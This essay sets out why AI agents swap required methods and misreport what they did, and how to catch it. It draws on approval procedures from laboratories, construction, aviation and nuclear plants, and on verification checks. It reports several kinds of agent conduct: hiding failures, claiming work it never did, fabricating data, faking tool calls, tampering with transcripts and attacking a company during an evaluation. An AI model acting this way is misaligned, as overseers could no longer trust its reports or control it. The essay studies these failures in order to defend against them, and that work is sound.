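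None of these studies compared models that differed only in their training, so this explanation remains a reasonable guess. There is a little evidence from GPT-5. OpenAI had taken specific steps to reduce deception in it, according to Guo and colleagues, and the model disclosed the problem in every task where the requested file didn't exist. But when the reading tool was broken, it answered without mentioning the failure in 62.5% of the tasks. If the training helped, it didn't carry over to this very similar situation.

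The explanation that agents misread instructions has the best experimental support, because changing the wording changed the behaviour in both the currency tests and Guo and colleagues' tests. But clearer wording could also help if the cause were something else. An employee who knowingly cuts corners will probably cut fewer after an explicit warning, even though he understood his job all along. The improvement in the currency converter is therefore compatible with confusion, with a habit of finishing the task by any means, and with some deliberate rule-breaking.

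Deliberate concealment is the hardest explanation to establish. It requires evidence that the agent noticed it had departed from the method and left this out because the user would object. The Xarelto log shows that the agent noticed, and the selected summaries of Gemini 3's reasoning suggest both awareness and intent. An omission alone doesn't establish either, since an agent may write its report from the original request without looking back at its errors.

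| Source | Models tested | What it can tell apart | What it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Apparently Claude in the 30 runs, with GPT-4o and Claude Code among the comparisons | A program that runs and an experiment that tests the claim | A knowing substitution and a mistake |
| Guo and colleagues | 11, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 | Failures that the agent reports and failures it leaves out | Hiding a failure and overlooking it |
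| The currency tests | Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro in most detail | The effects of vague and clear instructions | Confusion and willingness to break a rule |
| *The More You Automate, the Less You See* | The two systems' default models, except for o3-mini as The AI Scientist v2's coding model | Choosing by position in a list and choosing by content | Ignoring a required benchmark and having none to follow |

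The most likely explanation combines several of these. An obstacle stops the agent, its instructions don't cover the obstacle, and its training favours giving a finished answer over admitting failure. Deliberate concealment probably happens too, but nobody has measured how often.

The best remedy depends on the cause. If agents mostly misread instructions, the analyst can fix much of the problem by saying what to do when the model doesn't converge and giving the agent a place in the answer to report problems. If they sometimes conceal what they did, she also needs evidence beyond the agent's own account, such as the code it ran and its error log. She usually can't tell which kind of agent she has, so it makes sense to do both when the method is binding.

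## Asking permission to change the method

An agent told to stop and ask when a model fails also needs to know what to ask, whom to ask and what to do until somebody answers. Laboratories, drug factories, builders, airlines and nuclear plants already have written procedures for this, and an agent can borrow something from each.

### Laboratories and drug factories

ISO/IEC 17025 is an international standard for laboratories that test materials or calibrate instruments. The current edition, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), replaced some prescriptive requirements with performance-based ones but still restricts departures from a method. According to *Selection and Verification of Methods*, an unofficial restatement of the standard, a deviation must be documented, technically justified, authorised, and accepted by the customer.

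Suppose a test for lead in well water calls for a 500 mL sample, and the sampler comes back with 100 mL. In its guidance, the laboratory accreditation body CALA (2020) gives a smaller sampling container as an example of a deviation. A chemist can work out whether 100 mL is enough to detect lead at the legal limit, and the laboratory's manager can authorise the test. But only the customer knows that she plans to use the result in court, where the other side could challenge it, so the laboratory needs her acceptance too. She can give it in advance in the contract, which makes the smaller sample a pre-authorised fallback.

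CALA treats a deviation as a temporary departure from the method, which may or may not need validation. If the laboratory decides to use 100 mL from now on, it has modified the method and must validate the new version.

The standard also covers methods that work but are a poor choice. According to *Review of Requests, Tenders, and Contracts*, which restates another clause, a laboratory must inform the customer if it considers the requested method inappropriate or out of date. An agent that thinks the unstructured model has too many parameters for a small trial should likewise tell the analyst before it starts, but telling her doesn't release it from using the model.

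US drug law treats a single departure from a written procedure differently from a lasting change to it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019), at 21 CFR 211.100(b), requires manufacturers to follow their written production procedures, document the work as they do it, and record and justify any deviation. FindLaw's *Written procedures; deviations* (2025) has the same wording. Under paragraph (a), the quality control unit must review and approve any change to the procedures, a process that companies call change control.

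For example, an operator finds lumps in a powder after the required 20 minutes of mixing and mixes it for 5 more. He records the extra time and the reason. Recording the deviation doesn't make it permissible, but it lets the quality control unit see what happened. eCFR's *Production record review* requires that unit to check the records against the written procedures before the company releases the batch. If he needs the extra 5 minutes for every batch, the company should change the procedure, because the required time stays at 20 minutes however many deviations he records.

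### Substitution requests in construction

Builders request at least one substitution on most projects, according to OAA's *Reviewing Substitutions and Alternates*, a guide for architects in Ontario. The forms they use for these requests are the most useful model for an agent's request to change the method.

*Substitution Procedures*, a 2026 template from Los Alamos National Laboratory, covers methods of construction as well as products. A builder who wants to replace a specified method or product must identify its section in the specification and explain why he can't provide it. He must also compare it in detail with the proposed substitute, covering qualities such as performance, durability and warranty, and indicate every deviation. He then lists the changes that other parts of the work would need, states the effect on cost and schedule, and includes any applicable test reports.

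Washington State Department of Enterprise Services' *Substitution Procedures* (2025) puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the substitution and limits each request to one item. The department won't consider a request that benefits only the builder. It also rejects substitutions that a builder indicates or implies in drawings or product data without prior approval. Otherwise, a builder could list a different pipe on page 40 of a packet and later claim that the architect had approved it. An agent does much the same thing when it switches models and mentions the change in a footnote to its results.

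The person who evaluates a substitute may not have the authority to approve it. *The Perils of Substitutions* (Atkins, 2021) quotes section 3.4.2 of the architects' standard form. Except for minor changes, that section allows a substitution only with the owner's consent, after the architect has evaluated it and through a formal change to the contract.

### Aircraft and nuclear plants

When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a rule that specifies how to address the condition. 14 CFR 39.19 (eCFR, *May I address the unsafe condition in a way other than that*) allows anyone to propose an "alternative method of compliance" that provides an acceptable level of safety, but they may use it only if the responsible FAA manager approves.

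The FAA applies this strictly. According to its *Alternative Methods of Compliance* (2016), a mechanic needs approval to use a different fastener from the one a directive mandates, or a later version of the software. Approval is required even to correct an obvious typing error, such as lint-free "clothes" instead of "cloths". A single approval of such a correction covers every owner, so mechanics don't each have to guess what the author meant.

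Some directives call for an eddy-current inspection, which uses electric currents to find cracks in metal. If an earlier repair makes the readings uncertain, the owner needs approval for an alternative, even though the inspection is still physically possible. An agent should likewise ask for approval to use another method if the required model finishes with a warning that its estimates are unreliable. Such a run doesn't count as carrying out the required analysis.

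Some manufacturers reduce the number of requests by marking the critical steps in their instructions "required for compliance". Suppose the instructions call for a 20-gallon bucket to rinse a part, and the mechanic has only a 50-gallon one. If the rinsing step isn't marked, he can generally use the bigger bucket without asking, as long as he can still do the marked steps as specified and the aircraft is airworthy afterwards. If the manufacturer hasn't marked any steps, he has to ask before using the bigger bucket.

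A proposal has to include data showing that the alternative resolves the unsafe condition. The mechanic must have a copy of the FAA's response before he uses the alternative, and can't rely on verbal approval. The approval covers only the aircraft, directive and paragraphs it lists, and he has to enter it in the aircraft's maintenance records.

Under 10 CFR 50.55a(z), on eCFR, nuclear operators must also get authorisation before using an alternative to the engineering codes for parts such as pumps and valves. The operator submits the alternative and can argue either that it provides an acceptable level of quality and safety, or that complying with the code would cause hardship or unusual difficulty without a compensating increase in quality and safety. Changes to safety calculations come under the separate rule in 10 CFR 50.59.

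An agent can use the hardship argument too. If the required model would take nine days to run, and tests suggest that a faster one would agree with it to three decimal places, the agent can make that argument to someone who can approve the change.

An operator may also find an inspection impractical at its plant. It can then request relief, but it must base the request on limitations it encountered when it tried to comply. A prediction that the inspection would be difficult isn't enough. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may grant the relief but impose other requirements in place of the inspection.

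### Acting first in an emergency

Clinical trials have an exception for when waiting could hurt a patient. Under 21 CFR 312.30(b)(2)(ii), a US drug trial may change its protocol at once to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to participants, provided the team then notifies FDA and the ethics board. If a patient in the blood-pressure trial collapses because her pressure has dropped to 75/40, her doctor can stop the tablets before calling anyone.

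This exception applies only when a person faces an immediate hazard and the change is meant to remove it. A filing deadline or a statistical model that won't converge doesn't qualify, because neither puts a person in immediate danger. Stopping the tablets would not entitle the doctor to also change the trial's main outcome.

An agent that controls equipment might need the exception. If a protocol requires it to heat a flask at 80°C for six hours and the temperature starts to rise uncontrollably, it should turn off the heat and then report what it did. It shouldn't finish the experiment at 60°C without permission, because once the hazard is over there is time to ask.

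Since 2010 the FAA has had a process for handling urgent permission requests outside business hours, to avoid serious disruption to air travel. It isn't for airlines that failed to plan ahead.

### A procedure for an AI agent

The table turns these rules into steps for an agent that can't use a binding method, or has a good reason not to.

| Step | What the agent does | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
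| 1. Stop | Keeps the failed output and doesn't put a substitute in its place | Nuclear and aviation approval before use |
| 2. Name the requirement | Gives the method and the document, section and version that require it | The specification section in a builder's request |
| 3. Describe the obstacle | Gives the exact error and lists what it tried | Nuclear relief for impractical inspections |
| 4. Propose an alternative | Describes one change precisely enough for someone else to carry it out | One item per request in construction |
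| 5. Explain the effects | States what would change in the estimand, the guarantee and the comparison with other results | The builder's detailed comparison |
| 6. Give evidence | Supplies tests of the alternative and states their limits | The data in an aviation proposal |
| 7. Find the release authority | Sends the request to that person, or asks the requester to forward it | The customer, the owner or the FAA manager |
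| 8. Continue with other work | Does only what it could keep whatever the answer is | None of the five |
| 9. Record the decision | Notes who decided, when, why and what the permission covers | Aircraft maintenance records |

In step 5, the agent should mention all three effects even if one of them doesn't change. If it leaves out the estimand, the reader can't tell whether the estimand is the same or the agent forgot to check.

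Step 8 requires some judgement. An agent waiting for a decision on the main model can check the spelling of drug names or write the program for a table of side effects, but it can't draft the report's conclusion, which depends on the decision. Running the substitute on the real data in advance could save time, but anyone who sees the result may let it influence the decision.

### A model that does not converge

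Suppose the blood-pressure trial has 54 patients, of whom 29 attended all eight visits, and the mixed model with an unstructured covariance matrix doesn't converge. (This case is made up.) The sponsor has given the agent a copy of the data with shuffled treatment labels, and nobody on the team has seen the results by treatment group.

The agent can first try fixes that keep the required model. It can check for patients with two readings for the same visit, which can make the fitting fail. It can also start the search from different values, allow more iterations or use another search algorithm. None of these needs permission unless the plan also specifies those settings.

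If none of this works, the agent checks the plan for a fallback. The plan might contain this list, with an instruction to use the first structure that converges.

| Order | Covariance structure | Numbers to estimate | What it assumes about correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Unstructured | 36 | Nothing about their pattern |
| First fallback | Heterogeneous Toeplitz | 15 | They depend only on how many visits apart two readings are |
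| Second fallback | Heterogeneous autoregressive | 9 | They shrink by the same proportion with each extra visit |
| Third fallback | Compound symmetry | 2 | They are all equal |

Unlike compound symmetry, the two heterogeneous structures also let readings vary more at some visits than at others. The Toeplitz structure has 8 variances, one per visit, and 7 correlations, one per possible gap between visits.

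With this list, the agent fits the Toeplitz model without asking. If that model converges, the agent has to use it, even if compound symmetry would give a narrower interval. It might report, "The unstructured model did not converge in five attempts. This result uses the heterogeneous Toeplitz structure, the first fallback in section 6.2 of the plan. I have attached the error log." If all three fallbacks fail, the agent has to ask.

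It also has to ask if the plan names no fallback. It could send the analyst this message:

> Could you please forward this to the trial statistician, who must sign any change to the main model on the sponsor's behalf under section 9 of the analysis plan? Section 6.2 of the plan (version 2.0) requires a mixed model for repeated measures with an unstructured covariance matrix. The model has not converged, and the plan names no fallback. I found no duplicate readings, and I tried three sets of starting values, a higher iteration limit and a second fitting algorithm. The error log is attached. I propose a heterogeneous Toeplitz structure, which estimates 15 variances and correlations instead of 36 variances and covariances. The rest of section 6.2 would stay the same. The estimand would still be the difference in average change in blood pressure by the eighth visit, whether or not patients kept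 taking the drug. The new model assumes that correlations depend only on how many visits apart two readings are. If that is wrong, the false positive rate may not be 5%, and missed visits could bias the estimate. The result would also be less comparable with last year's trial, which used the unstructured model. To test the false positive rate, I shuffled the treatment labels 10,000 times. The proposed model found a difference in 5.2% of the runs, with a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points. Compound symmetry found one in 7.9%, so I do not recommend it. This test would not detect bias that arises because the drug affects who misses visits. I have not seen the real treatment labels, and I will not report a main result until the statistician approves a method. While I wait, I am writing the program for the side-effects table, which does not use this model. The report is due on Friday, so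 a reply by noon on Thursday would leave time to finish it.

The message deliberately leaves out any estimate of the drug's effect. If it included the Toeplitz model's estimate of −4.1 mmHg, with an interval that just excluded zero, the statistician would know that her approval would turn the trial into a success. If someone had already seen the results by treatment group, the message would have to disclose that.

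If the analyst replies, "Fine, whatever works," the agent still needs the statistician's decision and should ask again. If the statistician approves, the agent records her name, the date and the exact model, and uses that model for the main analysis only. If a secondary analysis of pulse rate fails in the same way, the agent needs to make a separate request unless her approval covered that analysis.

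The statistician could also refuse and have the report state that the planned model didn't converge. The agent could have avoided most of the rush by testing the program on the shuffled data a month earlier, when changing the plan would have been routine.

### An agent with preset limits

An agent doesn't have to ask about every adjustment if its instructions specify what it may adjust and how far. Wakabayashi and Ogawa (2026), in *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories*, tested an agent like this on measurements of 203 thin films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor.

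For each film, a fixed program calculated the Urbach energy, a measure of optical quality, by fitting a straight line to the film's absorption curve just below the absorption edge, the point where the film starts to absorb light strongly. The program accepted a line only if its R² was at least 0.995, where 1 is a perfect fit. If no line passed, it returned no value.

The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, first ran the program unchanged. If the program failed, the agent could try up to three times to repair the analysis within these limits.

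| Setting | Program's value | What the agent could use |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest acceptable R² | 0.995 | 0.989 or higher |
| Gap between the absorption edge and the fitted section | 0.03 eV | 0 to 0.08 eV |
| Greatest width of the fitted section | 0.40 eV | No more than 0.40 eV |

It could not alter the measurements or the definition of Urbach energy, so the quantity it was estimating stayed the same. If no repair gave a defensible value, it had to return "NaN" (not a number) and explain why further changes would be arbitrary. It also had to record software crashes separately so readers wouldn't mistake a broken program for an unsuitable film.

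The program produced values for 183 films, and the agent kept all of those values. It repaired 16 of the 20 failures and returned NaN for the other 4. For film 11, it tried a lower R² and two positions for the fitted section, but the film had no clear absorption edge. The agent recorded what it had tried and gave no value.

The agent could finish the task honestly by returning NaN, an option that many of Guo and colleagues' tasks lacked. Wakabayashi and Ogawa also told their agent not to ask for guidance, so it had to choose between making a permitted repair and returning NaN. They suggest that in a working laboratory, experts could review these exceptions later without delaying the experiments.

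The limits didn't make every repaired value reliable. In 13 of the 16 repairs, the agent lowered the required R², accepting a worse fit. Film 177 needed both the lowest permitted R² and a different position. Its value of 1,573, nearly three times the next highest among the repaired films, rested on nine data points, and wider sections of the curve weren't straight. The agent noted this weakness but accepted the value. A person should probably check results that a program could get only at the limits it was given.

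The agent also changed more than it needed to. Its instructions called for the smallest adjustment that would work, but for film 166 it lowered the required R² to 0.989 when a limit of 0.994 would have been enough to accept the line it used. For film 155, it loosened the R² requirement for a different calculation, which estimates the position of the absorption edge, although that setting wasn't on the list of permitted adjustments. The agent returned NaN for this film, so the change didn't produce a wrong value, but anyone writing such a list should state whether unlisted settings are off limits.

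Wakabayashi and Ogawa point out that the test doesn't show whether the agent would notice a bad value if the program ran successfully. They also didn't compare the 16 repaired values with independent measurements. The study shows that an agent can mostly work within preset limits and sometimes decline to give a number, but not that its repairs were correct.

The same approach would suit the blood-pressure trial. The plan could let the agent change the starting values and the number of iterations, give it the list of fallbacks, and require it to return "no result" if they all fail.

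### Delay, habit and silence

An agent working overnight may meet its first obstacle five minutes after everyone has gone home, then lose ten hours waiting for permission to change its method. Fallbacks authorised in advance prevent much of this delay. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Approval of American Society of Mechanical Engineers Unconditioned Code Cases* (2025) lets every nuclear operator use certain published alternatives without a separate request.

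But someone has to foresee the obstacle and judge the alternative beforehand. A statistician can anticipate that a large model might not converge, since this happens often, but she is less likely to anticipate that a clinic will record blood pressure in the wrong unit for three weeks. She may also be tempted to end a list of fallbacks with "or any other suitable model", which would give the agent back the choice that the plan was meant to take away.

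An agent that finds several obstacles at about the same time can ask about them in one message instead of interrupting someone repeatedly. It should still number the requests and ask for a separate decision on each, for the same reason that builders have to make one request per item. Otherwise, someone could approve a doubtful change to the main model because it came with a harmless change to a chart. Grouping doesn't help if the second obstacle appears only after someone has solved the first.

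A more serious objection is that people may approve requests out of habit. Atkins describes something similar in construction. When a project is over budget, the builder may offer a list of cheaper substitutes. The architect can explain that a product is unproven and looks inferior, but "the money argument usually wins", especially with a client who has hired him before. The list then goes into the contract, sometimes as cryptic handwritten notes with no product data.

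Someone supervising an agent faces similar pressure when the agent has a finished alternative, the deadline is tomorrow, and approving takes one click while refusing means finding another solution. Sending her fewer requests should help because she can give each one more attention, and a form that requires evidence makes an empty request easier to spot, but neither ensures that she reads the request. An agent can write a persuasive request for a bad substitute as easily as for a good one, so a polished request is weak evidence that the change is sound. For an important change, she could ask a second person to check the evidence without seeing the agent's recommendation.

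Sometimes nobody answers a request to change the method. Los Alamos's template normally gives the designer 15 days to decide, and if no decision comes in time, the builder must use the specified product. An agent should likewise go ahead with the required method if it is merely slow or expensive. If the method can't run, the agent must by default stop and report that there is no result, however long it has waited for an answer.

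This default can cause harm. A blood sample may spoil before the laboratory's manager wakes up, and stopping the payroll on a Friday leaves the staff without wages for the weekend. The agent can sometimes keep the choice open, for example by freezing part of the sample if the protocol allows it. For the payroll, the company could decide in advance that if the required calculation fails, the agent should pay last month's amounts, tell the staff, and correct any differences on Monday. It could also name a deputy who can approve a different method. If the company does neither, the agent will have no good option when the calculation fails, and the company should know that beforehand.

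## Showing that the required method was used

Once the statistician has approved the Toeplitz model, she still needs to know whether the agent used it. She can't tell from the estimate, since compound symmetry could give an equally plausible one.

A proof that a result is correct doesn't show which method produced it. *Vero* (2026) is a benchmark in which AI agents write software and mathematical proofs that the software meets its specification. One task involved the Munkres algorithm, which can assign workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. GPT-5.5, at two settings, and Claude Opus 4.8 all replaced it with a program that tries every possible assignment. That program is easier to reason about, and the agents broke no rule, because this part of the benchmark let them choose their own implementation. But a firm that had ordered the Munkres algorithm would have received a valid proof of a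 nearly useless program, because the number of possible assignments grows from about 3.6 million for 10 workers to about 2.4 billion billion for 20.

### Six checks

The table lists six checks, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | A substitution it catches | One it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's own statement | One that he noticed and admits | One that he overlooked or hides |
| A record of method, version, parameters and data | Version 4.3 of a library instead of 4.2 | A step that he did differently from how he wrote it down |
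| Inspection of code or logs | Compound symmetry in the line that fits the model | Work that he did outside the log |
| Known-answer tests | Another cipher instead of AES | AES from an uncertified library |
| Comparison with stored outputs | R's default quartile instead of SAS's | A method that agrees on every stored case |
| Independent double programming | A model that changes the estimate | A choice that both programmers made in the same way |

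The last three checks look only at the output, so they don't help if the method leaves no trace in it, as with the hand-washed jumper. The best evidence then is a witness or a record made at the time.

### The worker's statement and the method record

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files and to report how they had scoped the review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, its report claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. The researchers chose tasks that demanded thorough reading, so the rates may be lower on easier tasks.

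False statements are also common in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one of a separate set of cases, in which users had challenged the agent, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done," but it had sent the changes to the wrong repository.

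An agent's admission of failure seems more reliable than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, all nine unsupported reports claimed that the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but a reviewer with little time should probably check claims of success first.

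A record of the method makes a worker's claim to have used it specific enough to check. The rules for drug laboratories are a good model. 21 CFR 211.194(a)(2), reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 211.194*, requires a laboratory's records to state each method used to test a sample and where to find the data showing that the method is accurate and reliable for that product. The same section, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), requires the initials or signatures of the tester and a second person who has reviewed the original records. If the laboratory modified an established method, it must also record the reason and the data that verify the modification.

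An agent's record of a data analysis should likewise give the method, the software version, every setting that affects the result, and the exact data file. A reviewer can compare a version number with the log, but she has little to check if the agent writes only "I used the planned model."

### Reading the code and the logs

Logs sometimes show a substitution that the report leaves out. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* describes a run in which Agent Laboratory made up a dataset instead of using the one it was given. Its log shows that it did this to speed up the work, but its paper doesn't mention the change.

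The same research tested how much logs help a reviewer. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for four flaws, such as training a program on its own test data. It was right 51.4% of the time when given only the papers, which is close to chance, and 74.0% of the time when also given the logs and code. With the logs and code, it caught 78.3% of the flaws but also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

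Half the projects in each test had the flaw. If only 100 of 1,000 projects had it, a reviewer with the same error rates would flag 78 of those 100 and 270 of the 900 sound projects. Fewer than a quarter of the flagged projects would have the flaw, so a person would have to check each one.

Newer models do better, especially when told what to look for. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a report and the record of the work, and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 59.71% of them. A detector they built with the same model to check for common kinds of false claim found 86.98%, and about nine in ten of its flags were correct.

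A reviewer can also compare the code with the plan one step at a time. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) uses this approach to trace errors by agents that reproduce social-science results. For each discrepancy, a reviewer gets the exact lines of code and decides whether they are consistent with the written method, contradict it or leave out something it requires. A reviewer who reads only the code can easily miss an omission because no line shows it.

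Running the code helps too. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI reviewers found programs that ran without error but calculated the wrong quantity, and reports containing fixed results that didn't match the output of the submitted code. Human reviewers had not raised these problems.

Finding a reported number somewhere in the files is weak evidence that the required method produced it, so a reviewer has to ask which run the number came from. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write 135 research papers, of which 114 failed a check of whether they honestly described the work. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined a sample of the numbers in these papers and found 53 without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else, such as a different experiment or a rival method.

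She can make this easier by asking for output that only the required method would produce. If the agent's report has to list the variances and correlations its model estimated, she can quickly see whether there are 15, as in the Toeplitz model, or 2, as in compound symmetry.

Evidence can be recorded but too scattered for an auditor to find. In an experiment in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), three AI auditors examined the work of a coding agent that had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it, which can make a model look better than it is. The agent's report had dropped an important warning about this. All three auditors missed the problem because the evidence was spread across the records of separate experiments.

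### Known answers and stored outputs

In a known-answer test, the reviewer supplies an input whose correct output she already knows, as laboratories do for encryption code in NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program*. For a given key and message, AES produces one specific block of 128 bits. A different cipher has almost no chance of producing the same block, so even one match is strong evidence that the code implements AES. NIST also uses tests that run a cipher 10,000 times, feeding results back in as inputs, which can reveal errors that a single run would miss.

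Most methods are harder to identify by their output. A program that pays out 8 with two coins could be using either a greedy rule or dynamic programming.

Comparing new results with stored outputs from an earlier run of the required method shows whether something has changed, but not whether the earlier run was right. If last year's program used compound symmetry by mistake, a program that correctly fits the unstructured model will fail the comparison.

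Stored cases may also miss the behaviour that matters. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), researchers made small changes to working software so that it no longer behaved as documented, and kept the changes that its existing tests missed. An agent that reports "all tests pass" may therefore have replaced the required method with one the tests can't distinguish from it.

### Programming the analysis twice

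Drug companies usually check an analysis by independent double programming, in which the second programmer works from the analysis plan. If the first programmer fitted compound symmetry and the second fitted the required model, their results will usually differ, and they have to find out why. Matching results are good evidence that the planned method gives the reported figure.

This check can't show how the data reached the programs, so it would miss repeated early looks at the results. It would also miss a software default that both programmers accepted, as with the first quartile.

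Two copies of one AI model are a poor choice for the two programmers, because they are likely to misread a plan in the same way. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research that found a reviewer using a different model can notice errors that one using the same model misses, though the reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence.

A separate agent can also write tests for the first agent's code. In one example in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), the tester found numerical errors that the coder had missed, and its feedback led to corrections. But agents are unreliable at writing tests from a specification alone. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four agents' tests missed a violation of the specification on 18–35% of tasks and rejected correct code on 15–27%.

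### Inputs on which the methods disagree

A discriminating test uses an input for which the required method and its likely substitutes give different answers. The table shows how many coins three programs would use when the coins are worth 1, 3 and 4. The third is a greedy program with the right answers added for every amount up to 20.

| Amount | Dynamic programming | Greedy rule | Greedy rule with stored answers |
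|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 22 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

An amount of 5 can't distinguish any of the programs. An amount of 6 exposes the greedy rule, but only 22 exposes the program with stored answers.

The reviewer should therefore keep some inputs secret. The greedy rule uses too many coins for exactly a quarter of the amounts between 21 and 1,000. If she picks ten amounts from that range at random, she has about a 94% chance of catching the third program (1 − 0.75¹⁰). If the worker knows her ten amounts in advance, he can add those answers too.

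*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether coding agents cheat, keeps some of its tests hidden for this reason. It flags a program as suspicious if it passes every visible test but fails even one hidden test, because agents often combine a partly working method with stored answers and so pass many of the hidden tests. A person then makes the final decision, since a bug can also make a legitimate program fail a hidden test.

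Reading the code can reveal stored answers. *TestJack* (2026) recommends listing the numbers and pieces of text in the new code and looking for any that also appear in the tests. A shared 0 is probably harmless, unlike a long, exact expected answer.

A discriminating test works only against substitutes that the reviewer has thought of. A program that tries every combination of coins would also pay 22 with six coins. To rule it out, she could ask for a much larger amount and time the program. For the blood-pressure model, she could simulate data in which many patients miss visits and the correlation between readings fades quickly over time. Compound symmetry would then tend to give a different estimate.

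She also has to make sure the program she receives is the one she tested. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that its final program produced the required reports, but the file it submitted differed from every version it had run. Comparing hashes of the tested and submitted files would reveal this kind of change.

### The closing report

Suppose the agent in the blood-pressure trial finishes with this report: "I analysed the data using the mixed model from the plan, with minor adjustments for convergence. All checks passed." Each part could be true, but the statistician can't tell whether "minor adjustments" means more iterations, which didn't need permission, or a different model, which required it.

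A closing report should cover five things. The entries here are made up.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Method required | Mixed model for repeated measures with an unstructured covariance matrix (analysis plan 2.0, section 6.2) |
| Method used | The same model with a heterogeneous Toeplitz matrix. The attached record gives the software version, settings, data file and hash of the program. |
| Every departure | Only the covariance matrix differs, because the required model did not converge. If correlations do not depend only on the gap between visits, the false positive rate may not be 5%. |
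| Who approved it | The trial statistician, in writing, at 10:40 on Thursday, for the main analysis only, before anyone had seen results by treatment group |
| What was not run | The pulse-rate analysis, which needs its own approval. Nobody has programmed the main analysis a second time. |

If there were no departures, the agent should write "none" instead of leaving the entry out.

The entry on departures follows *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI-generated mathematical proofs. The entry records where each departure occurred, what kind it was and what it leaves unproven. It also distinguishes a claim proved by a different argument from one that answers a different question. A different argument is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but not for someone who asked for a check of the author's own proof.

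### Logs that an agent can edit

A log is weaker evidence if the agent could have changed it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to Smyth and colleagues, the evaluation organisation METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the incident. Some agents expected the scoring system to read their transcripts and were testing ways to tamper with them. The software that runs the agent should therefore keep its own log where the agent can't write to it.

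An independent reviewer can also be too lenient. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge re-grade 30 of the papers from *Into the Unknown*, it passed twice as many as the first. In another test, a language model accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers. A simple program that compared each number's context with the files accepted only 7, but it failed to confirm about half of the numbers that did have support. Treating every unconfirmed number as false would therefore mean rejecting a lot of honest work.

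Checking also costs money. Suppose a second programmer costs $3,000 and an undetected substitution would cost the company $40,000. Hiring her pays off only if there is more than a 7.5% chance that she will catch a substitution that the cheaper checks missed. Reading the line of code that fits the model takes a minute, so the company should do that first.
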